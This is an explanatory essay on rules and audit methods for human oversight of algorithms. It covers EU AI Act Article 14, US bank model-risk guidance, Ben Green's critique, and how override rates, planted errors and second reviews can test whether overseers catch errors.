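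Sound methods can also fail a test. Under the Basel standard, each trading desk must compare daily profits and losses from its risk model with those from the bank's main pricing systems. If the two differ too much over 250 days, the desk must stop using the model to calculate its capital requirements. The European Commission found that desks were struggling to pass even where the model might not be at fault. In June 2026, it adopted a regulation that would keep the test for three years as a monitoring tool, with no direct effect on capital. The Commission also wanted to stop EU banks from losing business to competitors in countries with looser rules, a reason unrelated to whether the test works.

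## Rules that require human oversight, and ways to audit it

A bank or hospital can decide in advance which result will trigger a review, but the review achieves little unless somebody has the authority to act on it. Some rules therefore specify who must watch an algorithm and what that person must be able to do. The European Union has such a rule in law, while American bank supervisors have published guidance that banks don't strictly have to follow.

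### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The chair company's sales forecast wouldn't count as high-risk, but software that ranked applicants for its factory jobs probably would.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

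- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt.

How much a provider must do to enable human oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

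Article 14 sets a stricter requirement for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each of them would wrongly accept 20% of false matches, and their errors were independent, both would accept only 4%. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities on the grounds that it is disproportionate. This exception is worrying because police officers can be poor judges of such matches. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

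The article requires that overseers be able to override an output, but it sets no standard for how often their overrides should be right. The requirement that they remain aware of automation bias is also weak, since a person can know about the bias and still accept wrong outputs.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A regulator could use a checklist to confirm that the hiring software has a stop button and that its manual mentions automation bias, but would need an experiment to find out whether recruiters reject bad rankings. The participants in the heart-sound experiment were free to reject any of the system's advice, but most didn't notice that it had deteriorated.

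The requirements for many high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier and postponed them, giving companies more time to prepare. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The amendment also clarified a grace period for existing systems, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It did not change the wording of Article 14.

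### What American supervisors ask of banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models, known as SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* centres on "effective challenge", meaning critical review of a model. The reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

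Validation, the work of checking whether a model performs as expected, has three parts:

1. Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, assumptions and data. At the chair company, a reviewer might notice that recorded sales understate demand in months when the warehouse ran out.
2. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's outputs with what happened. The company would compare its forecasts with its sales.
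3. Through ongoing monitoring, they check whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. A new competitor nearby would be a reason to look again.

The guidance recommends more rigorous checks for models that affect more money or have more important uses. It also recommends that banks validate models they buy, even if the supplier won't reveal the code.

Article 14 mainly covers a person's power over the system she oversees, including the power to override a single output. A recruiter with every power in Article 14 could reject one bad ranking after another without anybody repairing the software that produces them. Effective challenge concerns the model itself, so it is closer to the decision the chair company's manager faced after his bad half-year.

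Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to work out suitable controls for them. If a bank replaced a statistical credit model with an AI agent, the guidance wouldn't cover the agent, even though its choices would probably be harder to check.

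The old guidance, SR 11-7, told banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track how they performed. It treated a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need revision. The new guidance doesn't use the word "override". It refers instead to overlays, which are changes a bank makes to a model's output, and lists them with adjusting or redeveloping the model as possible responses when a model gets worse.

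The two texts also differ on limiting a model's use. Under SR 11-7, a bank that found significant deficiencies was supposed to stop using the model, or use it only under tight constraints, until it had fixed them. SR 26-2 suggests limits on use mainly when a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, and it doesn't mention withdrawing a model that fails. A bank can still do everything SR 11-7 recommended, but SR 26-2 leaves some of those steps out. Overlays can hide a failing model, much as the planner's monthly corrections could.

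### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks most oversight rules rest on a false belief about people. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

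An agency can get round a ban on fully automated decisions by having an official approve every output without reading it. Green argues that giving officials real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because they often choose the wrong outputs to override. Rules for meaningful oversight tend to call for officials to disagree with the algorithm when necessary, understand how it works, and weigh other information. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people more likely to trust wrong recommendations, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check.

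He also argues that the rules can do harm, because an agency that points to a human overseer can adopt a poor algorithm with less opposition, then blame the overseer when the algorithm fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Yet the investigators hadn't chosen the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

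Green's best example of muddled reasoning is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It then upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that can't change any decision has no use. Evidence can influence a sentence without settling it, as a witness's testimony does, and that is a fair answer to Green in general. But it doesn't fit this ruling, because the court defended the use of the score by pointing out that it had made no difference.

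Green is somewhat too pessimistic about human ability. He mentions the Allegheny County study, in which hotline workers often resisted wrong scores, but gives more weight to studies with worse results. In research published after his article, law students who could open the cited pages caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes. So people can sometimes oversee an algorithm well, but an agency can't tell from a general rule requiring oversight whether its own staff will.

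Green therefore wants to replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to take several steps:

1. It rules out uses that would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. Green puts police facial recognition in this category.
2. It considers how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. If the decision follows clear rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm can do most of the work. In between, people decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.
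3. It tests people and the algorithm together, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it.
4. It publishes its reasons, its evidence and a plan for monitoring the overseers. The public or an elected body must approve them before the agency can start.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, already applies a procedure like the last step to surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report on the proposed use and get the city council's approval.

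Testing first would be a big improvement on assuming that oversight works, but it has drawbacks. The agency needs test cases with known answers, which may be hard to find. Waiting also does harm if officials would have made better decisions with the algorithm. This is a real possibility, since people did better on average with AI than alone in the review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. However, an average across many tasks is a poor reason to trust a particular agency's algorithm, and an agency that can't show any benefit has a weak case for using it. A city council would also still need independent experts, because it is better placed to decide whether a use is acceptable than to spot a flaw in an accuracy test.

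### Redesigning the overseer's job

A more detailed warning comes from the technology unit of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The unit's report, the European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), isn't a statement of official policy. It lists 12 mistaken assumptions:

- About the system: that it will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.
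- About people and systems together: that automation doesn't influence human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that the supervisor has the authority to decide, that people and machines work better together, that the supervisor has suitable tools for overriding, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's faults.
- About the supervisors: that they know what to do, are able to do it, and have the right intentions.

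Several of these assumptions failed at once in Poland's job centres. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training, and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An inspector with a checklist could still have recorded that each job seeker's category was subject to human oversight.

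The assumption about intentions is the easiest to overlook. The report describes an experiment in which professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some advised by an AI designed to reduce bias and others by one that wasn't. They were no more inclined to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and tended to put their company's interests first. Better training in how the AI worked wouldn't have changed their goals. The report's evidence is uneven, though. For example, its account of failures in IBM's cancer-treatment software cites only a Medium post.

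Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight often fails, citing Green's work, but they try to design the overseer's job properly. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To achieve this, an overseer might have to do one of three things, in increasing order of difficulty: take over when the system breaks down, catch individual errors, or work with the system to do better than either would alone. An organisation that decides which of these it needs can avoid asking for the hardest one by accident.

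An overseer can step in only if she has authority, skill, willingness and an accurate picture of the situation, and if she can act in time and without excessive burden. Gaube and colleagues want compliance officers to enforce laws and contracts, alongside the people who correct single outputs and those who redesign the system. A radiologist who can't retrain a faulty tool can then report it to someone who can have it retrained.

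Gaube and colleagues turned these ideas into a template that an organisation fills in to record who watches the system, what information they get, who can halt it, and when. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example had two official overseers, and completing the template revealed that each might leave a problem to the other. They tested whether the template helps people plan, but not whether better plans prevent harm. They also concede that real-time oversight may be impossible for systems in which many AI models or agents interact.

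Johann Laux has proposed building distrust of the overseers into the system. According to the European Union report, his principles include rotating overseers, sharing decisions among several people, publishing test results on how well oversight works, and letting people challenge decisions in court. He doesn't claim this would make AI risk-free.

The two sides agree about much of the evidence and differ mainly over what an organisation must prove before it starts using an algorithm. Green would not let an agency use one until it had shown that people could oversee it, whereas an organisation can complete the template without showing that its overseers ever catch an error. Once a system is in use, an audit can show whether its overseers catch errors.

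### An audit in which the override rate misleads

Auditors often look at how frequently people override a system, because the organisation usually has that figure already. Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Green describes European and British guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An agency might therefore regard a substantial override rate as proof that its staff are using their own judgement.

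Suppose software at a benefits agency classifies each application as eligible or ineligible, and officials can reverse its answer. Two offices each handle 1,000 applications and override the software in 120 of them, or 12%. In each office, auditors establish the right answers by fully investigating all 120 overridden cases and a random sample of 200 cases in which officials accepted the software's answer. The investigators don't know what the software or the official decided.

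| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 120 | 120 |
| Overrides that were right | 24 (20%) | 72 (60%) |
| Software errors among sampled accepted cases | 40 of 200 (20%) | 29 of 200 (14.5%) |
| Estimated right decisions without overrides | 800 | 800 |
| Estimated right decisions with overrides | 728 | 824 |

In the first office, the software was wrong in 20% of the cases officials overrode and 20% of those they accepted, so they would have done just as well choosing cases to override at random. Their overrides fixed 24 errors and created 96, leaving the office with 72 fewer right decisions.

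In the second office, the software was wrong in 60% of the cases officials overrode and 14.5% of those they accepted, so the officials had some ability to recognise its mistakes. Their overrides increased the number of correct decisions by 24. Both offices had the same override rate, so comparing those rates would not have revealed the difference between them.

Chance could account for some of these figures. In the first office, the 95% range for the gap between the two error rates is about nine percentage points in either direction. The officials might be slightly better than random at choosing cases, but they are very unlikely to reach the 50% needed for their overrides to do more good than harm.

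Setting a target for the override rate could make decisions worse. If the software is right 99% of the time and managers expect staff to override 10% of its answers, at least nine out of ten overrides must be wrong. A low override rate isn't reassuring by itself either. Officers who follow a tool in 95% of cases may be deferring to it blindly, or they may be right to follow it that often.

This kind of audit takes a lot of work. If each investigation takes two hours, the 320 cases in each office take 640 hours. Investigating only the overrides would take 240 hours and would still show whether they did more good than harm, but auditors would learn nothing about the errors that officials had accepted. The agency could save time by sampling the overrides too, but its estimates would then have wider ranges.

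Scoring overrides against outcomes is the best-tested check on overseers. Researchers have used it to compare bail judges with an algorithm, and the US hurricane centre scores its forecasters every year. When the decision can keep auditors from seeing the outcome, as with bail, they need statistical methods and records from many judges. The experiments with feedback give some reason to hope that showing overseers their scores would improve their overrides, but none tested this directly.

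### Other ways to check the overseers

An agency can investigate why overrides go wrong, which scores don't explain, by having officials record a reason for each override. In the first office, auditors might find that officials made 60 of their 120 overrides because an applicant's income "looked wrong", and that only 6 of these were right. Officials might have made another 20 because a document was missing, and been right in 14 of them. The agency could then tell staff to stop overriding on a hunch about income, and change the software to check for the document.

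Each note explaining an override takes only a few minutes, but the requirement may discourage good overrides because officials can avoid writing one by agreeing with the software. Asking for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases too would reduce this incentive. Officials can also make up a respectable reason afterwards, so the notes are most useful alongside scores. Allegheny County required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for some overrides. In 2022, Green listed this practice among those that researchers still needed to evaluate.

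Auditors can plant errors to test whether overseers are paying attention. They don't have to wait for outcomes because they already know the answers. In security screening, software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of bags at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught or missed each one. The European Union report recommends this as a model for overseeing other systems.

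The tests take working time, and someone has to make sure that no planted error affects a real decision. Measuring an official's detection rate accurately also requires many tests. If she catches 12 out of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Researchers measured detection this way in the experiment with teaching videos. But a subtle error in a benefits decision is harder to fake convincingly than a gun in a suitcase. If the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones, the results will overstate how well overseers detect real errors.

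A second reviewer can catch mistakes that only the first one makes. The second reviewer can check the first one's decision or judge the case without knowing it. Judging blind takes more effort but prevents the first decision from influencing the second. If two officials each get 20% of yes/no cases wrong, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in 32% of cases and both be wrong in only 4%. That advantage shrinks if both have seen the same misleading software output, so the second reviewer should not see that output either.

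Reviewing every case twice roughly doubles the work, so most organisations would have to use a sample. That leaves errors in the other cases undiscovered, and by the time auditors find an error in the sample, the applicant may already have lost the benefit. The European Union report suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. In support of second reviews, the report cites one of the laboratory studies of them, by Schikora in 2010. But disagreement between two reviewers doesn't show which one is wrong, so an agency would often need a third person or further investigation to settle a case.

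The easiest check is to record who can stop the system. The record may show that nobody can, or that the person with that power never sees the results. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A record of who had that power would have shown this before the results came out.

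The template that Gaube and colleagues tried in four fields includes such a record. Completing it takes a few meetings, and someone has to update it when people change jobs. A name on a form doesn't prove that the person could act in time, so an organisation should also hold a timed drill in which the overseer tries to stop the system on a quiet day. The benefits agency would need a plan for processing applications while the software was off. Without one, an official who suspected a serious fault might reasonably hesitate to stop it, because every applicant would have to wait.
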